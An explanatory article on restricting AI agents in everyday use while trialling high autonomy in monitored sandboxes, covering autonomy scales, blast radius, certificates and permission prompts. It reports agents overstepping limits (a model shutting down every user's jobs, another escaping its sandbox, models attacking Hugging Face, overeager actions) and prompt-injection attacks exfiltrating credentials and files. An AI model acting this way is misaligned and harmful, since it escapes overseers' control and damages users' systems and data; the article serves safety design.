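# Restricting AI agents in everyday use while testing high autonomy in sandboxes

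## What it means to restrict everyday use and confine autonomy to trials

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent may search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages or place orders, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Anyone who uses agents has to decide how much the agents may do and how closely a person watches them, and these decisions can differ across an organisation. One approach is to restrict and closely supervise agents in everyday work, and to let them act with little supervision only in isolated, monitored trials.

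The design has three parts: restricted deployment, sandboxed trials and promotion. Most use is restricted deployment, meaning everyday use in which the organisation deliberately limits the agent's access, its permitted actions or the people who may use it. The organisation also runs separate sandboxed trials, in which an agent acts with high autonomy inside an isolated computing environment while a monitor (a person or a program) watches and can raise an alert or stop the run. Promotion is the decision to allow in everyday use an ability or a degree of autonomy that agents have so far had only in trials.

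For example, a company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. In everyday use, the agent reads each invoice and drafts a payment, and an employee releases the money. In the trial, the same agent pays a copy of last year's invoices from a simulated account, and nobody steps in unless the monitor raises an alert. If the trial goes well, the company may let the agent pay real invoices below a set amount on its own.

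A different kind of limit restricts who can use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one AI model. Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards (filters and classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions) in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic, the developer, gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

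### Autonomy, agency and the two kinds of sandbox

Autonomy is how far an agent's designers mean it to act without its user's involvement. Agency is what the agent is able to do, given its tools and access. People often use the words interchangeably, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, treats them as separate levers and gives an example of each without the other. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, yet it may have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking its sums. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user before acting has more agency and less autonomy. (The essay also sets out five autonomy levels, from a user who directs everything to one who only observes.)

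Restricted deployment can limit either an agent's autonomy or its access to tools. A sandboxed trial gives the agent more autonomy, and it can also allow broader access to tools because they act on copies of, or stand-ins for, real systems.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. Software developers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds them for agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools a model can use, barriers that keep it from breaking into the machine hosting the sandbox, and control over what it can contact across a network. A sandbox can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, an agent that is well isolated from its host machine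 can still email strangers if it has an open internet connection.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some relief from penalties or rules. The EU AI Act provides for such schemes. The shared word causes confusion with technical sandboxes, but a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and need not isolate the product, which may be serving real customers. A company can also run an agent in a technical sandbox without any regulator knowing. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the technical kind.

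### Why a more reliable agent can carry more risk

The reasoning behind the design fits in one line:

expected harm = probability of failure × damage if it fails

Training and safeguards mostly lower the first factor, while restriction and isolation lower the second. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Using it for "damage" gives a cautious upper estimate, since most failures do less damage than the worst case. Some invented numbers show how the factors trade off.

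| Agent and access | Chance of failure per task | Damage if it fails | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless agent, one folder of files | 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Reliable agent, live customer database | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| Reliable agent, copy of the database in a sandbox | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |

The reliable agent fails a tenth as often as the careless one, but its expected harm per task is ten times higher because its access makes each failure a hundred times more damaging. It would have to fail only once in 10,000 tasks to match the careless agent's expected harm of $10 a task. The gap widens further if people give the better agent more work, as they tend to. The reliable agent's expected harm is $100,000 a month at 1,000 tasks, compared with $1,000 for the careless agent at 100 tasks.

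*How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier, Anthropic's engineers would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine. The engineers expect progress in training and safeguards to keep reducing the chance of failure, even as the damage a failure could cause grows.

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. In its system card, Anthropic reported that the model took reckless or destructive actions at an unusually low rate, but that the consequences were worse when it did. When a researcher asked an earlier version to end one evaluation job, it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic attributed the added risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses this allows, and found no decline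 in its conduct. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces Anthropic's overall verdict that this was the best-aligned model it had released (the one whose conduct best matched its developers' intentions) and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic used an analogy that the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes. A seasoned mountaineering guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the guide's skill takes them onto harder ground.

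Reducing the first factor is not enough, partly because it never reaches zero. Anthropic measured how often attackers could take over its Claude Opus 4.7 model by hiding instructions in material the model reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in around 5–6% of cases. A hard limit on access does not depend on guessing the cause of failure. If a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whether the trouble starts with a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself.

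Estimates of the first factor can also change. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An organisation can usually list what an agent's permissions cover with more confidence than it can estimate how often the agent will go wrong. That list can still be wrong, and Anthropic reports that many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment.

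The formula uses an average, so it treats a small loss every week and a ruinous one every few decades as the same. A low expected value is therefore little reassurance when the harm can't be undone. Anthropic seems to have had this in mind when it urged outside users of Mythos Preview to keep it out of settings where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse, however rare such actions had become.

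### Learning at a bounded cost

Organisations need trials as well as restrictions because an agent that must ask before every step reveals little about what it would do without asking. UK AISI notes that testers find it hard to predict which tools a model will need for a complex task, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue aims of its own. To find out, somebody has to let the agent run. If it fails repeatedly in a sandbox, the organisation loses only computing time and staff hours.

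Isolation also makes autonomy more practical. Anthropic says that people can relax their oversight when an agent is tightly contained, and it publishes a ready-made isolated environment so that its coding agent can work unattended, without approval for each action.

Restricting agents means giving up useful work they could have done. Anthropic argues that this loss is growing, because agents can now do jobs that once took a person or a team, and that the benefits of adoption far outweigh the drawbacks as long as developers can make the products safe. It expects models as capable as Mythos Preview to reach more users as defenders strengthen critical systems and safeguards mature. The restrictions are therefore meant to be provisional. An organisation that runs trials but never extends the tested autonomy to everyday use gives up that work and spends effort on trials, but gets only the benefit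 of restriction.

### The view that nobody should build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers oppose building the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ranked agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The highest level is fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

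They then examined how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy and privacy. For some values, the effects are mixed. A more autonomous assistant, for example, helps its user more but is also more likely to replace an employee. For privacy, safety and security, they found only increased risk. On security, they argued that below the top level of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. But an agent that writes and runs new code can open security breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

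Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in nuclear defence as a warning. In 1980, by their account, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error came to light only because people checked one warning system against another. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against such harms. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and argue that any future AI with general human-level ability should not be fully autonomous either.

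*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions the proposed ban but instead treats autonomy as a design decision. An agent's autonomy does not have to rise with its capability, since developers can build a very capable agent and still require it to consult its user before each action. On this view, the developer's main choice is how much autonomy to allow for each use, and a ban on the highest level leaves most of that choice open.

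A second answer depends on how full autonomy is defined. If it means acting outside constraints set beforehand, an agent that can write and run any code inside a sealed environment is not fully autonomous. On that reading, the ban is nearly compatible with allowing high autonomy only in trials. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for new methods to verify that agents stay within their intended limits, which is hard to do without trials. But their ranking supports a broader definition, under which creating and running new code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous. That definition would cover ordinary products such as Anthropic's chat service, which already writes and runs code in a container that lasts for one session.

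The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether sandboxes can contain the agents tested in them. If an agent can get out of its sandbox, its owner has built the kind of agent that Mitchell and colleagues warned against. Their worry has become more pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported. Mitchell and colleagues worked at Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, when they wrote their paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that society does not yet know how to build such agents "fully safely".

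### The view that release teaches what trials cannot

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has long defended something close to the opposite position, which it calls iterative deployment. It puts each system into use, learns from what happens, and applies the lessons to the next. *How we think about safety and alignment* ties this approach to OpenAI's view of how AI develops. The company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with outsized caution and at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to study the current one in real use. It therefore claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and it argues that gradual release also gives society time to adapt. In *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called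 the strategy one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard.

The current version of the argument has better evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that none of the existing evaluations had captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only ones that the company judged to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

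A competitor's experience supports the same conclusion. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen kinds of assessment. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic says this is because the worst actions are rare and very long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in automated tests.

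This is strong evidence that testing beforehand is not enough, but much weaker evidence for wide release. In both cases the lessons came from a restricted deployment, with monitored use by a company's own staff, and OpenAI credits those limits for its ability to find the problems and pause. OpenAI also says that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and that it might then test them in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments or limit them to trusted users.

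The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers the underlying assumption of gradual, continuous progress too strong. If ability jumps between one system and the next, lessons from the old one may not apply to the new one, and users will be the first to discover the difference.

OpenAI's position has since changed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the proposal would require safeguards before each increase in capability. Supporters of the split should still accept the central point of iterative deployment, which is that testing cannot end when an agent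 passes a trial. Agents therefore have to be promoted in small steps, with monitoring and a way to reverse each step.

### Containment and transfer

The design rests on two assumptions. One is that the trial stays contained. In the table above, the sandboxed agent's expected harm was $0.50 a task because the sandbox capped the damage at $500. If one failure in a hundred escapes the sandbox and does the full $100,000 of damage, expected harm rises to about $1.50, which is still low. If half of them escape, it rises to about $50, and the trial is in effect a poorly supervised deployment. The escape rate may also rise as agents become more capable, since they may find gaps that earlier ones missed. The long-running model that OpenAI described got out of its sandbox during an evaluation and posted its work publicly, where earlier models had given up.

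The other assumption is that trial results transfer to real use. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks in the trial, and the organisation gives it access to the live database, expecting an average of $100 of harm per task. If real users, longer sessions and messier data raise the failure rate to one in 50, the average is $2,000. The trial would then have contributed to the harm, because without its result the organisation might never have granted access.

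## Choosing an autonomy level for each kind of action

An organisation needs a way to describe degrees of autonomy to decide what agents may do in everyday work and what they may do only in a trial. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels named after the user's role, and several later frameworks borrow this scale.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene |
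|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The user, with help from the agent on request | Controls the whole job; the agent does nothing without a request or approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Edits the plan and the work, or takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | The agent | Pauses the agent, comments and asks for changes, but may have no way to take over |
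| 4 | Approver | The agent | The agent | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | The agent | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imagined agent that gets the same request at each one, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user decides what to look up, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. At level 2 the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps some of the work, such as the data analysis. At level 3 the agent does the research but asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further. At level 4 the agent still asks questions, but narrower ones, such as asking the user only to confirm the report format it has picked. At level 5 it delivers a finished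 report and resolves any obstacles itself.

They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that takes expertise, and level 4 for jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception is a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. A sandboxed trial qualifies as long as the sandbox contains the effects of the agent's actions.

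The "user" in the scale can be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent might get its approvals from a program. An organisation that wants a person to give them has to specify that.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Practice at the oil company ExxonMobil supports the claim by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who run oil and gas wells. It could do more, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well. Zheng and colleagues compare this with how companies treat staff,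 who may need approval for tasks they are fully able to do. The paper gives no figures on how often either system would have failed with more freedom.

A developer can give an agent less autonomy than it is capable of handling, but Zheng and colleagues treat capability as the upper limit on the autonomy level an organisation should allow.

Restricting an agent also takes more of people's time as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. The checking takes 100 minutes for every hour the agent works, so one person can't keep up with even one agent. Running agents in parallel multiplies the checking. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a supervisor may be able to follow one agent in detail, but not hundreds. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the blogger addyo writes that some people may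 already be running hundreds or thousands.

Usage data suggest that people move away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million tool calls that its models made for outside customers. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had switched from approving to watching. In the customer data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to approving each step becoming impractical as the steps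 multiply, and adds that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Claude itself classified the tool calls, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. So the level the developer chooses is only a starting point, unless the developer or employer stops users from changing it.

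The same data suggest a less demanding form of low autonomy, in which an agent stops for approval only before irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so an agent taking 200 actions an hour would need fewer than two approvals an hour. The share will vary a lot with the type of work. Nearly half of these calls were for software engineering, and an agent that pays bills would have to stop far more often. Still, an organisation that can't approve every action may well be able to approve the irreversible ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual acts. An agent can then act alone within the rules, ask for approval in borderline cases, and refuse or escalate anything outside them.

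### Other scales and what a single number hides

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes another scale, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, based on the range of tasks a system can do without oversight. It runs from a single automated task to every task. The unsupervised calculator agent described earlier would be at or near the top of the user-role scale, but at the bottom of this one.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers from T0 to T4 for agents at banks and other financial firms, based on what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue. At T2, a person approves every material action, and the approval log has to show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, even if approval is required.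 A firm can test its reviewers by slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

This test can expose an approval step that has no effect in practice, which a scale of intended autonomy would miss. But it requires logs from real use, so a firm can't confirm the tier before the agent starts work. Hsu and colleagues also argue that a higher tier can be the safer one. An agent that works alone but has a well-tested way to stop safely may carry less risk than one that relies on a bored supervisor.

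Some evidence standards are hard for any current agent to meet. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the five user roles to agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, and specifies the evidence required for each. No agent had formally passed even the first check, because no benchmark reported both measures that check requires.

Level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's scale, on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise when a situation is beyond its competence. The agents in that study were only at level 2, even though they sent email and ran commands on their own.

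| Scale | What "2" means |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User and agent plan and work together |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, as described by Lassiter and Bent | The system automates a range of tasks, and a person stays ready to take over |
| Hsu and colleagues | A person approves every material action |
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent only gives advice |
| Mirsky, as described in *Agents of Chaos* | The agent completes well-defined subtasks alone but can't reliably tell when to hand over |

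A supplier's claim that its agent is "level 2" therefore tells a buyer very little without the name of the scale.

Even on one scale, a single agent may operate at several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation could be level 1 while a "deep research" mode ran at levels 3 to 5. On business platforms, people built agents at levels 1 to 2, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5, and a new email or database change could trigger one with nobody involved.

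An autonomy level also doesn't specify what the agent can access or change. Hsu and colleagues compare a fully autonomous agent that can only read with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Judged by their actions alone, the autonomous agent is less risky, although it might not be if it can read very sensitive data.

### How to sort the actions

For these reasons, it makes more sense to assign levels to actions than to whole agents. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) already does something similar by setting autonomy separately for each skill, and *Soei* (2026) does so for each class of coding task. Both require evidence before a level can rise. An organisation can sort an agent's actions in three steps.

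1. List everything the agent's permissions allow, including actions that nobody plans to request.
2. Rate each action on four points: whether the organisation can reverse it, how many people or systems it can reach, how much money or sensitive data is at stake, and how soon somebody would notice a mistake.
3. Give each action its own level in everyday use, and decide which actions or higher levels to confine to a trial.

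Hsu and colleagues list twelve classes of action, which are a starting point for judging reversibility. The list begins with reading and analysis, moves through drafts, internal records and messages to outsiders, and near the end includes moving money, changing access permissions and creating further agents. The type of action is only part of the risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also considers what the action affects and whether untrusted material may have influenced the agent. For example, reading a public price list and reading a patient's records are the same type of action, but a leak of the patient's records does far more harm.

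How quickly a company detects a mistake matters because an action can usually be reversed only for a limited time. If a bank can recall a payment for one day and the company checks its accounts once a month, the company should treat the payment as irreversible.

The worst of the four ratings should set the limit, because an average can look acceptable even when one rating is disastrous. Zheng and colleagues first assess what the agent can do, then look for an autonomy level with acceptable risk. If even the lowest level is too risky, they say, the organisation should redesign the application before using it.

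For some actions, no approval step is strong enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says that when an action could cause irreversible harm greater than a firm can tolerate, the firm has to withhold the permission from the agent or send the action through a separate process that involves no agent, because detecting the harm afterwards doesn't help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise separates absolute bans from risk scores, which can determine whether a permitted action needs extra approval but can't override a ban.

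The last check is for combinations. Hsu and colleagues warn that one agent may retrieve data, a second build a transaction and a third submit it, so that together they do something none could do alone. A single agent's permissions can combine in the same way.

### A worked example: the supplier-invoice agent

In this example, a company receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, the largest for $80,000. All figures here are invented. The autonomy levels are those of the user-role scale.

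| Action | Can the company undo it? | Reach and stakes | Time to notice a mistake | Everyday use | Trial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Suppliers' prices and account numbers | Days, from the logs | Level 5, with read-only access | – |
| Match invoices to orders | Yes | One internal record | Same day | Level 4: the agent asks about mismatches it can't resolve | Level 5 |
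| Draft payments | Yes, by deleting the draft | One draft | Same day, when an employee reviews it | Level 2: an employee can edit or take over any draft | Level 5 |
| Send payments | Rarely | Up to $80,000 per invoice | Up to a month | No: an employee sends them | Level 5, from a simulated account |
| Change bank details | The record, yes; payments already sent, rarely | Every later payment to that supplier | Weeks, when the supplier complains | No: an employee phones the supplier first | Level 5, on a copy of the supplier list |

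One rating isn't enough for an action like changing a supplier's bank details. It is an update to an internal record that an employee can reverse in seconds, but payments go to the new account until someone does. If the supplier bills $10,000 a week and complains after six weeks, one wrong edit has cost the company $60,000. An agent that can also send payments could redirect a supplier's money and then pay it out with no employee involved. In everyday use, the company should not give one agent both permissions, even if the agent does well on each in a trial.

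The risk in sending payments depends on whether the agent or an employee holds the permission. If the agent holds it and has to wait for an employee's click, the money goes out without approval when the waiting step fails. That can't happen if the employee sends the money from their own account, though the two designs look the same on screen.

The restriction takes up more than three hours of an employee's time each working day, at two minutes per payment for about 100 invoices. If 70 of those invoices are for less than $500 and the agent could pay them on its own, the employee would need only an hour for the rest. So the company might split "send payments" into two actions, one for payments under $500 to known suppliers and one for everything else, and run its first trial on the small payments. Even those could add up to nearly $35,000 a day, so the company would want a daily limit as well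 as a limit per payment.

In the trial of bank-detail changes, by contrast, the company can include forged requests and count how many the agent accepts. It may learn that the agent should never have this permission, which is also a useful result.

### Autonomy certificates

A company that buys an agent may want an outsider to confirm the agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that record the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party would issue the certificate to the developer. This could be a government body such as UK AISI, a non-profit such as the testing organisation METR, or a company.

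To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain autonomy level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Any change to the agent's specifications or environment could void the certificate. For example, a developer that added a tool that can alter a database would have to apply for renewal, although a minor change might get a faster review.

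Feng and colleagues also sketch how to measure an agent's autonomy level. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its results reach a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If not, testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it succeeds, and the amount of involvement it needed determines its level.

This method partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An agent that acts entirely alone but gets most of the tasks wrong will fail the first round, so it won't count as level 5, even though an organisation worried about damage would most want to know about that agent.

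There are other reasons to doubt that a developer's certificate would tell a buyer enough. Hsu and colleagues argue that a vendor's certification can't settle the tier on its own, because the buyer's settings help determine it. Anthropic's usage data also support this doubt. If users come to approve more actions automatically, the agent becomes more autonomous in practice, but nothing would trigger a renewal of the certificate because the agent's model and tools haven't changed.

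Hsu and colleagues instead propose a record for each deployment. It lists the agent's tier, setting, permitted and prohibited actions, and controls, with evidence for each. It also lists the changes that would void the record. A named person at the firm signs it. The firm can rely on its own documents, run tests itself, or pay an independent assessor to run them. The record is closer to the invoice table than a single certified level would be, but the proposal is still a working draft.

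The rules for running such schemes are also unfinished. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes its own agent certificates but acknowledges that there is no formal protocol for issuing, renewing, suspending and revoking them. It is unclear how much testing each level should require. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, but leaves the numbers to the engineers. Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones.

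## Restricting what agents can do in everyday use

Once a company has decided which actions its agent may take, it needs ways to enforce that decision. Five methods are common, but none enforces it completely.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Wrong edits and deletions | The agent leaks what it reads | An employee has to make every change |
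| Approval before an action | Mistakes that the reviewer notices | The reviewer approves a mistake | Staff time and attention |
| Limits on files and network | Damage or contact outside the limits | The agent misuses something inside them | Setup, repeated whenever the work changes |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen password or key after it expires | Someone misuses it before then | Software to issue and renew credentials |
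| Limits on who may use the model | Misuse by people the developer hasn't vetted | A vetted user, or the model itself, does harm | Useful work by everyone left out |

### Limits on what an agent can reach

Read-only access is often the simplest restriction. Anthropic points out that a company can use an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to the live system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing but not deleting, or for all three. With the middle setting, the invoice agent could save new drafts but not delete old ones.

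None of these settings stops an agent from leaking data. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's own defences had no basis for flagging it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the transfer.

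A network limit is usually a list of permitted addresses, and permitting an address means permitting everything the service there can do. Outsiders reported that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could cause Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network limit didn't prevent this because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic now blocks any such request that doesn't carry the session's own credentials. If the invoice company lets its agent collect invoices from a file-sharing site, it should check whether the agent can also upload files there.

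Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A key stolen at a random moment keeps working for about six months on average if the company replaces its keys once a year, but for three and a half days if it replaces them weekly. Even an hour may be enough to empty an account, so the credential should also have few permissions. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the agent's environment and gives each session a token with narrower rights, which can be cancelled without locking the user out.

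### Why asking more often can mean less oversight

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

The company added a sandbox on the user's machine, in which the agent can write to its project folder but has no network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. The company also introduced "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews actions in the user's place. This reviewer caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised to try to finish the task.

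The two percentages measure different things. The sandbox lets the agent do the 84 things it no longer asks about, but limits the damage they can do. The user might have refused some of them if asked.

The 83% also comes from a small sample. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company tested the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, so about nine got through. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase the code's history. The reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

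Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

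The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they handled more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a company's staff behave like the testers, asking them to approve 50 harmless actions before a dangerous one would lengthen the company's record of approvals but reduce the chance that somebody stops the dangerous action from about one in six to one in twenty.

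The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee with a live database. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers let its agent run for longer. In real use, Anthropic found that among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But people choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

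The programmer Simon Willison objects that an AI reviewer is itself unpredictable, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Anthropic partly agrees, since it describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and still tells customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate unless such reviews are rare, unhurried and done by someone who knows the system.

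People do seem to read requests that ask for a real decision. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual actions in the August data, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Many of those rejections were probably about preference rather than danger, but they suggest that users had read the plans. The invoice company could have an employee approve the day's payments as one list, with a separate request for any payment that is unusually large or goes to a new account.

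### Three products, three kinds of user

Anthropic uses a different form of isolation in each of its three main agent products. The right form depends largely on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Damage possible | Demands on the user | What the customer's security staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Little; it cannot reach the user's files | None | Nothing runs on the customer's machines for them to watch |
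| Claude Code, for developers | A sandbox on the developer's machine | Harm to the project folder, and more if the user approves an exception | Must understand the commands | The agent runs directly on a machine they can monitor |
| Claude Cowork, for office staff | A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one | Harm to the folders the user shares | Chooses the folders, but need not understand commands | Very little while it runs; they can collect event logs afterwards |

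The container is the safest of the three but the least useful for long work, because it keeps nothing between sessions. Claude Code can do much more, but its safety depends partly on the user's expertise. A developer can usually tell what a command will delete, but an accounts clerk can't, so asking the clerk for approval would add work and very little safety. Cowork therefore sets a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a command.

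Cowork's boundary has a drawback that Anthropic did not foresee. The virtual machine that isolates the agent appears as a single process to the security software that companies run on employees' computers, so that software cannot monitor what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs, but these do not provide live monitoring. On the four ratings used for the invoice agent, the design reduces how much the agent can reach but increases the time before anyone notices a mistake.

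The boundary also covers less than it first did. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic has since moved the part that decides what to do next outside the machine, though the code it writes still runs inside. Connections to other services also let the agent act beyond the shared folders. If an accounts clerk connects Cowork to the company's bank, the virtual machine does not limit the payments Cowork can make.

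### How much autonomy users grant

Users can undo many of these restrictions, and Anthropic's data from 2026 suggest that they increasingly do. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

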